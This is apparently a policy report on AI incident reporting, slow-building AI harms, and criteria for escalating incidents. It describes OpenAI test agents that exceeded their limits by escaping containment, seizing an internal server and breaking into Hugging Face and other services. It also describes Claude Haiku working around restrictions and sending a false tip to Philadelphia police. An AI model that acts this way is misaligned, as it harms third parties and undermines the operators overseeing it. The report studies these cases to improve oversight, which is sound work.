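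OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July.) On 19 July OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity inside its own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files their models had collected. The two companies compared their findings and realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

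Accounts differ on when OpenAI realised its agent was responsible. Two people told Reuters it was on 16 July, after OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI's own report gives the date as 20 July. Reuters' sources may have confused the realisation with the customer enquiry, which happened at about the same time, but a four-day difference matters when a legal deadline is 72 hours.

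It is harder to say when the government knew. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI approached the company about the attack, so federal officials probably knew of a break-in by an unidentified AI agent around 16 July. An unnamed source told reporters that OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported a White House official's statement that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing.

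Neither account gives a day. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had contacted the bureau. When members of Congress asked OpenAI which agencies it had informed, the company named none in its reply, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Fifteen state attorneys general also wrote to the company asking for more details, CyberScoop reported.

OpenAI had earlier signs of the problem. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the same hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, added some protections and restarted its cyber tests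 on 7 July, one day before the incident began. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### The same events under each clock

No deadline in the table above applied to OpenAI in July. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. New York's law was not yet in force, H.R. 9477 was still a bill, and the federal guidance did not exist.

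The next table shows when a report would have been due if each duty had applied, depending on which event the deadline is counted from.

| Length of clock | From the 27 June alert | From the 5 July alert | From the 20 July finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 30 June | 8 July | 23 July |
| 7 days (H.R. 9477) | 4 July | 12 July | 27 July |
| 15 days (California) | 12 July | 20 July | 4 August |

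If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, OpenAI met all of them, although it had no legal duty to report. It told the victim that day and the public the next. If Reuters' sources are right about 16 July, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 19 July, and OpenAI would probably have missed it.

If counted from 27 June, the two shorter deadlines would have passed before the incident began on 8 July. A report on 4 July might have prompted an official to ask why the test was still running. But the staff on call had looked at the activity and decided that it could continue, so they probably would not have reported it. OpenAI took twelve days from the start of the incident to recognize what its models had done, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced that delay.

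A clearer reporting trigger might have covered what OpenAI found on 5 July. Under the October definition, it was already an AI control incident because agents had broken their operator's limits and taken over a server, even though no outsider had yet been harmed.

Under H.R. 9477 the answer is less certain. The bill excludes evasive behaviour that appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not suggest that it would do the same there. OpenAI could argue that its released products behave differently. CyberScoop reported OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the ordinary ChatGPT settings. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking of assigned targets, which did not include its own network or another company. The exclusion therefore probably wouldn't apply.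 Even so, the bill would cover the incident only if the Commerce Department had designated the unreleased research model as covered.

If CIRCIA's final rule covers companies like Hugging Face, it would have required Hugging Face to report the attack by about 14 July, since the company detected it on about 11 July. CISA would then have had the victim's account of an attack by unknown AI agents nine days after OpenAI discovered that its own agents were breaking into systems. A single office with both pieces of information might have contacted OpenAI that week.

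Hugging Face went to law enforcement and OpenAI investigated privately, until the two companies found matching credentials. Of the five sets of rules, only the voluntary guidance lists coordinating with affected parties as a separate practice. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had broken into four accounts at four other services, whose owners also had to wait for OpenAI to contact them.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

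A much smaller incident took longer to come out. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

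Anthropic reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some of them run by federal agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

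None of the binding rules would have required a report. Nobody was hurt, nobody broke into a police computer, and a small model might not meet the thresholds in H.R. 9477. The October guidance fits better because its examples of control incidents include unauthorised communication with outsiders.

Even an event this trivial warrants some kind of report. The police had no way of knowing that a machine had written the false tip, and a more plausible one could have sent detectives to an innocent person's door. A short email from Anthropic would have let the police rule the tip out. For an event like this, telling the affected party promptly is more useful than filing a formal report with a federal agency.

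### Why incidents go unreported

Nobody knows how many similar events there have been. Johnson reported that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. If those systems miss an incident, the developer won't know to report it.

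Even victims who know about a cyberattack often don't report it. The FBI spent about seven months secretly inside the network of Hive, a gang that locked companies' files and demanded payment, which let investigators count the victims themselves. Christopher Wray, then the bureau's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Companies worry about being sued, losing customers and seeing their share price fall, and calling the FBI may not get their files back. AI developers have the same worries and also fear that the government will pull a product from the market.

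Aviation has done better, partly because of a crash that a near-miss report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew of things that went wrong or nearly did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) lists the system among its references.

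Two features of the system encourage people to report. NASA, which runs it, has no power to punish anyone, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and no crime or accident was involved. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned. It receives tens of thousands of reports in a normal year. The reports are very good evidence that a problem exists, but they can't be used to measure how common it is, because people choose whether to write.

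The aviation system also takes reports from individuals, while the AI rules mostly put the duty to report on companies. Individual reporting could have helped at OpenAI, where some staff had seen the agents behaving strangely in May and June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance. An engineer with a confidential channel to an outside office could have described the behavior without first persuading a manager. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed its protection for employees who speak up.

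The comparison with aviation is weak in one respect, because pilots report partly to protect a personal licence and AI engineers have no licence to protect. They mainly fear their employers, so a ban on retaliation would help them more than a regulator's promise of leniency. H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would create something closer to the aviation model, with a voluntary NIST programme for reporting AI flaws and a national database.

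### Vague thresholds and floods of minor reports

A broad reporting trigger brings in trivial reports, but narrowing it means missing serious events. Suppose there were 2,000 escapes between June and August and developers had reported every one. The receiving office would have had to read about 22 reports a day, and the Hugging Face incident would have been one of the 2,000.

Companies raised this objection to CIRCIA, telling CISA that its proposed definition of a reportable incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to a legal alert on Mondaq (2026). They also complained about duplication. A Government Accountability Office panel heard that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says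 CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quoted National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements.

Settling these arguments has taken a long time, since Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022. CISA planned its latest public meetings for March and April 2026, but a lapse in Homeland Security funding pushed them to June. It then expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The draft had reached the White House for review by 6 October, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that it was still there on 10 November. H.R. 9477 would give the Commerce Department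 180 days to decide which models and developers the bill covers, which looks optimistic given CIRCIA's record.

Aviation avoids much of the problem by using separate channels. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident or of any event on a list of specific failures, such as a fire in flight, which a pilot can recognise without legal advice. People can report anything less serious to NASA, where analysts read the reports and pick out the urgent ones.

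An AI version could require a call within 24 hours for a few events that an engineer would recognise at once: an agent has entered an outside organisation's systems, someone has stolen model weights, or a model has kept running after an order to stop. Lesser control incidents and near misses could go into a monthly file. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to call by 21 July, and the events of 27 June would have appeared in the monthly file. That might not have stopped the attack, but other developers running similar tests could have learned what to look for if the receiving office had passed the information on.

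SB 53's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is hard to apply quickly during an incident. California is reconsidering its approach. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

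### What the states have received so far

There seems to be no public count of the incident reports California has received under SB 53. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 1 January 2027. Until then, journalists will find it hard to learn more because the reports are exempt from public-records requests. New York has no reports to count because its reporting duty has not begun.

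California also receives developers' summaries of risk from internal use, whether or not an accident has happened. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. They are confidential too.

The first public figures may be hard to interpret because so few companies fall under the law. A total of zero could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody noticed, or that every incident fell below the threshold, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

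## Detecting harms that build up slowly

Incident reports tend to miss gradual harm, partly because each case has other possible causes. Suppose a teenager who spends four hours a day on a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner, becomes suicidal. The chatbot may have made things worse, but so may bullying, or a depression that began before the teenager installed the app. A doctor, a parent and the company could honestly disagree about the cause.

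A small increase in risk can be hard to detect even across many cases. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so among 10 million users of an app, about 1,400 would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. A 5% increase in risk would add 70 deaths, but chance alone typically moves a total of that size up or down by about 37 from one year to the next. Nobody has a list of which people who died had used the app.

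Comparing AI users with similar people who don't use AI becomes harder once most people use it, because the remaining non-users are likely to differ in age, income and much else. Some non-users are also exposed indirectly, because an employer or a benefits office uses a model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes AI's causal role in harm as often indirect, diffuse and unpredictable, far more so than that of smoking.

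### Finding a signal in complaints

Drug regulators have a similar problem, since most symptoms that follow a pill would have occurred anyway. They collect reports from doctors and patients and look for pairs of drug and symptom that turn up unusually often. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which Britain's medicines regulator uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. It is the share of one product's reports that mention a problem, divided by the share for all other products:

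PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here is an invented example for a companion chatbot.

| | Complaints mentioning self-harm | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companion chatbot | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other apps | c = 250 | d = 49,750 | 50,000 |

Self-harm appears in 4% of complaints about the chatbot and 0.5% of complaints about other apps, a ratio of 8. An agency can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people use the chatbot, which the company may not disclose.

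Analysts usually call a result a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, as in *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance, and chance alone gives a value above 4 a little less than one time in 20. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* also requires the bottom of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to be above 1. The chatbot's result easily meets all these criteria, with a chi-squared of about 212 and an interval from 5.8 to 11.1.

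But this is only a signal. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma*, a study of cancer drugs, treats such results as hypotheses, not as measures of absolute risk or causation. Lonely people may be more likely to choose a companion chatbot. A newspaper story about one death may have prompted 30 of the 40 complaints. Complaints unrelated to self-harm also affect the ratio. If 500 of the chatbot's other complaints were about a billing error and the company fixed it, the ratio would double to 16.

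The method can also miss a real harm if every app in the comparison group harms its users equally, because the ratio would then be about 1. An agency that compared 400 apps on 50 kinds of complaint would make 20,000 comparisons, and about 1,000 of them would pass a one-in-20 test by chance. Analysts therefore have to apply a stricter standard when they make many comparisons.

Under-reporting is a bigger problem. Suppose an app with 10 million users causes 100 cases of serious harm a year. If people report 5% of them, the agency receives five reports a year, and they may not all arrive in one place. If publicity then raised the reporting rate to 20%, the agency would receive 20 reports and might conclude that the app had become four times as dangerous.

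The United States has no national database of this kind for chatbots. The FTC accepts complaints about them, but its complaint system is mainly a tool for investigating fraud.

### How 15 reports stopped a vaccine

In 1999 a few weak signals were enough to suspend RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. During its trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 others had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been chance. But federal advisers asked for monitoring after the vaccine's release in August 1998, and officials created a search term for the condition in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. The Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention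 run VAERS, which collects reports from manufacturers, doctors and families.

By 7 July 1999, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, in infants given the rotavirus vaccine. That number did not appear unusual. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares the reports with the number of cases expected by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and counting one week after each dose gives about 29,000 infant-years. New York hospitals had recorded 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years before the vaccine was introduced, so about 15 cases would have occurred in those weeks by chance. VAERS had received 11 reports of cases within a week of a dose.

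But VAERS receives only some of the cases. If doctors had reported half of them, the real number would have been 22. Twelve of the 15 infants had also fallen ill within a week of a dose. So the CDC looked for better data. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never received the vaccine. The 314 figure was based on a single case, and the confidence interval for the adjusted relative risk was 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, the rate within a week of a dose was 292.

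None of these sources was conclusive, but their findings were consistent, and in July the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November. Waiting would do little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and more data would arrive before it began. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. Later studies estimated the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 recipients, according to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*.

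The CDC could do this because it knew how many doses doctors had given, how common the condition had been before, and, at Kaiser, which sick infants had been vaccinated and when. Officials have almost none of this information for a chatbot. Users' exposure has no clear date like that of a vaccination, and the company may replace the underlying model several times in a year. Users would also lose more from a four-month suspension of a popular chatbot than infants would from postponing a vaccine outside the disease's season.

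### What crash reports have and have not revealed

The closest US equivalent of VAERS for an AI product is a system for reporting car crashes. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. The order applies if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Makers of driverless cars must also report many less serious crashes.

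Four of these reports led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, that raised concerns about how the system performs when glare or dust obscures its cameras. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later. NHTSA advanced the investigation to the next stage, an engineering analysis, in March 2026, more than two years after the death.

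Late and missing reports are a wider problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asked Tesla why it had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's internal data led to under-reporting. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 revision of the order for doing little about companies that under-report.

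Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that ends without a crash. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near children getting off. It hit nobody, so Waymo had no crash to report, and NHTSA learned about it from the news, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought earlier cases were likely. The director of its defects office later asked Waymo about a letter listing 19 such incidents under Texas and Austin law.

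Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 over school bus safety violations, but the violations continued. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the new software was in every affected car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Reporting was much faster after a collision. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day (NHTSA, 2026).

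NHTSA partly makes up for the gaps by combining sources. Owner complaints, crash reports and news stories led it to investigate Teslas running red lights. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, 44 of which apparently came from complaints.

The crash reports cannot show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers, because companies don't have to say how far their cars have travelled. A fleet with 50 crashes in 100 million miles has five times as many reports as one with 10 crashes in 5 million miles, but only a quarter of the crash rate. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes because it learns of more of them.

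In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined requests to add mileage and near misses to its crash-reporting order. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for finding defects, but it leaves safety comparisons to the companies. Senator Markey's office objects that Tesla compares its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older, and counts a crash only if the driving system was on within five seconds of it.

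### Psychological harm from chatbots

AI companies have the fastest data on distressed users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed these users. OpenAI also chose the definition, did the counting and decided whether to publish. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report aggregate usage statistics. If every large company published the same count each month, outsiders could at least see whether it jumped after a company released a new model.

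Official health data take much longer to reveal a harm. A death certificate gives the cause of death but not the apps the person used. The main federal survey of high-school students' health takes place every two years, and the results come out about a year later. A harm that began just after one round might not show up for three years, and even then only if the survey had a question about chatbots.

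Outside researchers could study gradual harms better if they had access to users. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed about 1,000 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier. But the participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A more convincing study would give a random half of its volunteers a version of the chatbot that ends long conversations and compare the two groups' health. Only the company can run that experiment on its product or let others run it. European law gives approved researchers a right to some data from the largest online platforms, while American researchers mostly depend on companies to invite them.

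### Job loss

Employment has the best official statistics of the three harms. The government interviews about 60,000 households every month and publishes the results within weeks. But the sample includes only about one household in 2,200, so an occupation with 300,000 workers would have about 140 people in it. If AI eliminated 5% of those jobs, the sample would have about seven fewer workers in that occupation, a change smaller than ordinary sampling error. Analysts could therefore detect such a loss in the monthly figures only after it had grown or continued for a long time.

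The figures also do not show why jobs were lost. An employer may cut staff because of interest rates and credit AI to impress investors, or cut staff because of AI and blame the economy. Some jobs disappear without layoffs because firms stop hiring junior workers. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about their condition and their use of AI, but the answers do not show what happened to particular workers.

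Private payroll records can help detect gradual harms to employment. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used data from the payroll company ADP to study workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, these workers' employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed workers. This is strong evidence that something changed for young workers in those jobs, but weaker evidence that AI was the cause. Technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the later rise in interest rates could also have contributed.

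The government could test the explanation by matching its business survey to the wage records that employers file with the states, then checking whether firms that adopted AI later hired fewer young people than similar firms that didn't. The wage records arrive quarterly and several months late, so any warning would be delayed, but the household survey can't be used to make this comparison.

### Errors in government decisions

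Government errors should be the easiest of the three to measure, because the government makes the decisions and keeps the files. But it can still miss errors when few people appeal. In the benefit office example, the model wrongly turned away two people a month at each office. If one in ten of them appealed, each office would get only one extra appeal every five months.

Harm from an automated system can continue for a long time even when most of its decisions are wrong. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system to accuse claimants of fraud. The system made fully automated findings for nearly two years. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong. The software was much simpler than a modern AI model, but people who had lost their jobs had the same trouble contesting its decisions.

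The food-stamp programme has a better method, in which state reviewers re-examine a sample of cases, including rejections, whether or not anybody complains. But the Agriculture Department publishes the error rates about nine months after each fiscal year ends, so an error that began in October 2025, at the start of fiscal year 2026, would first appear in mid-2027. The department also doesn't publish separate rates for cases that involved an AI model.

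A monthly check would be quicker. Suppose that each month reviewers re-decided 2,000 valid claims chosen at random from all 5,000 offices. They would expect to find two mistakes if the model wrongly rejected one valid claim in 1,000, as clerks used to, and ten if it rejected five in 1,000. An agency could also introduce a model in a random half of its offices first, which would create the comparison group that is missing for most AI harms.

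All of this requires staff. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was speaking about AI agents in general and wanted to give them minimal privileges. Still, an agency without the staff to review a model's work as it happens will probably struggle to review a sample afterwards. A hurried reviewer may not help much either. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can exercise judgment.

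### The wait for a new federal survey

Filling several of these gaps would require asking the public new questions, which federal agencies can't do quickly. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions. Most agencies estimate that the process takes six to nine months, usually with at least three months of public comment, according to *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*. A survey on companion chatbots proposed in January might not reach its first respondent until September, and by then many people would be using a different model.

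Agencies must repeat this process at least every three years, even for an existing collection. NHTSA asked for comments on renewing its crash report collection on 4 March 2026, two days before its three-year approval was due to expire. It received 14 comments in 60 days, four of them from one person, and left the reporting order unchanged. On 26 May it had to open a second comment period, lasting 30 days.

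*Don't just poke holes in the PRA*, a 2025 paper from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the Paperwork Reduction Act's comment periods rarely produce anything useful and that the delay often leads agencies to postpone or abandon important data collection. The law does serve a purpose, because somebody should check that the reporting agencies require is worth the time it takes. NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on its crash reports. The Niskanen Center also sees benefits in the White House review and proposes letting approvals last five years.

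Agencies can sometimes avoid the wait. The Act exempts investigations of specific individuals or entities, according to ACUS's *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a guide from the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. NHTSA can therefore question Tesla about late reports without months of clearance. In September 2025 the FTC sent questions about companion chatbots to seven companies, fewer than the ten that would trigger the Act's clearance requirement. Such inquiries are useful when officials already suspect a particular person or company, but they can't measure how common a harm is among the public.

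Agencies can also ask for emergency approval, which the Census Bureau used in 2020 to start a survey on the effects of the pandemic within weeks. A gradual harm would be less likely to qualify. Agencies could instead get approval now for a short set of questions about AI use, mental health and work, and add them to existing surveys. Officials will need figures from before a harm began to compare with later ones.

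### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. If they thought officials might read those conversations, some would stop, including people who have nobody else to talk to. A system that searches conversations for signs of self-harm could also search for political opinions or immigration status, and a later administration might be tempted to use it that way. Stolen records would be dangerous too, even without names, because a few details about someone's job and family are often enough to identify them.

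Defenders of wider monitoring reply that the government needs only totals, so it never has to see a conversation. A company can count the relevant conversations on its own servers, and an independent auditor can check the method. Many companies already scan conversations for safety reasons, so publishing a total would reveal little more about any user. This argument is weaker for companies that don't scan, since a duty to count would give them a reason to start scanning.

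Agencies can also remove identifying details before they publish individual reports. NHTSA withholds personal information and the last six digits of a vehicle's identification number, and gives the month of a crash but not the day. When a company reports totals, it can add or subtract a small random number so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. A change of up to 20 makes no practical difference to a count of 15,000.

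But it would make a count as small as five useless, and rare harms produce counts that small. Totals also can't show whether the people who had worrying conversations later went to the hospital. Researchers need individual records to answer those questions, and the least intrusive way to get them is to ask for volunteers. Researchers could then link the volunteers' chatbot use to their medical records, as Kaiser linked vaccinations to hospital stays. People who volunteer may differ from those who refuse, but a biased sample of 50,000 users would still be far more informative than five complaints a year.

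## Judging how serious a case is and who takes charge

Once a warning or report arrives, officials have to decide how serious it is and which agency should lead. The United States has had a method for making these decisions about cyber incidents since 2016. It has no equivalent for AI, although a task force that President Trump announced in October 2026 has begun work on parts of one.

### The federal method for cyber incidents

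Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama signed in July 2016, gives three parts of the government a lead role. The Justice Department, through the FBI, leads "threat response", which means finding the attackers and disrupting them. Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads "asset response", which means helping victims repair their systems and warning others with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. A private victim stays in charge of its own network.

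For a significant incident, the agencies also form a joint team called a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. They formed one in December 2020, within days of the discovery that Russian spies had entered federal networks through software made by SolarWinds. Agencies rate incidents on a six-level scale, and those at Level 3 or above count as significant. The AI examples in this table are illustrations, not official scores.

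| Level | Test, in brief | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential | Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police |
| 1 Low | Unlikely to affect public safety, national security, the economy or public confidence | An agent makes a small unauthorised payment |
| 2 Medium | May affect them | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 3 High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect | Pumps stop in a dozen towns |
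| 4 Severe | Likely to have a significant effect | Pumps stop in a large city for days |
| 5 Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives | Pumps stop at several hundred utilities |

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan explains how to put the directive into practice. It dates from December 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. CISA published a draft replacement in December 2024, shortly before the change of administration, but does not seem to have issued a final version.

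### Where AI does not fit

The method in the 2016 directive works well enough when a criminal uses a model to attack a water utility. The FBI looks for the criminal, and CISA helps the utility. The main difference from earlier cyberattacks is that the model's developer has a record of the criminal's requests and can close the account. The directive gives developers no role, but the FBI can still contact them.

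It works less well when the AI system itself acts. At Hugging Face, the attackers were agents running a test for OpenAI. The cyber scale considers an attacker's apparent intent, which is hard to judge when the attacker is software looking for test answers. OpenAI was the source of the attack, the main witness and the company best placed to stop it. If its agents had copied themselves to outside servers, someone would have had to work out where they were running and what they might do next. The directive doesn't assign that job to anyone, and CAISI, whose staff might be able to do it, did not exist in 2016.

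A capability that nobody has used yet is even harder to judge. The directive's definition of a cyber incident can include a flaw that nobody has exploited, such as a weakness in a pump controller. A model that can find hundreds of such weaknesses probably doesn't count, because it isn't a flaw in anybody's system. A model that gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus is outside the definition altogether.

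Senior officials handled one such case, Mythos, in meetings in April 2026. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in talks with Anthropic about how to respond. That can work for one model, but two officials this busy can't do it every month.

### A proposal for AI escalation criteria

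*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. An official would work through them in order. Most of the criteria would also work inside one government.

1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Do existing rules exclude the subject, as some do for military uses?
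3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these means immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others? If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
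6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Will permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The third criterion copies a public health rule that requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. The possible results are "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) and "discard". An incident that reaches Level 4 escalates only if it also needs other countries' help.

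Suppose that on Monday a developer discovers that a customer has used a jailbreak to get working attack code for a pump controller used by about 300 American and Canadian utilities. On Tuesday the pumps stop in two small towns, and by Wednesday in 40.

On Monday nothing triggers immediate escalation, because the code isn't one of the listed weapons and the developer still controls its model. There is also no harm to grade, but the case probably counts as a near miss that affects 300 utilities, so the result is an alert. On Tuesday an assessor would grade the two outages as a group, perhaps at Level 3, and the alert would stand. On Wednesday the group reaches Level 4, and because Canadian utilities have the same controller, the case escalates. If the customer had obtained help with a pathogen instead, the case would have escalated on Monday.

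Monday's discovery would probably be a Level 1 or 2 on the federal cyber scale, below the threshold for a joint team. The new criteria would help by giving the government a formal reason to warn all 300 utilities a day before any pump stops.

This assumes that the developer reports its discovery. An official who had heard only from the two towns might stop at the first question. That happened when Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten documented cases, which came out as five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a role. AI's role will also be unconfirmed for most of a real crisis, so it would be safer to treat "unknown" as "possibly" until someone has checked.

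The trial also showed how much the results depend on the assessor's judgment. The team escalated two cases because of their total effect: thousands of users making sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, and about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious mental distress. Under the numerical definitions, each case scored Level 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach Level 4 in any, and the scale had no way to combine the scores. The team that wrote the criteria also did the grading, so another group might have reached different results.

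A gradual harm that never stops would also keep the alarm on permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set limit. For example, a benefits agency could accept that staff wrongly reject one valid claim in 1,000 and escalate if the rate stayed above two in 1,000 for two months. It would have to measure its normal error rate before introducing an AI model.

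### When to act on an uncertain threat

A severity scale doesn't settle whether to act on a threat that may turn out to be imaginary. A simple rule is to act if

p × L × a > C

where p is the probability that the threat is real, L is the loss if it is, a is the share of that loss that acting now would avert, and C is the cost of acting.

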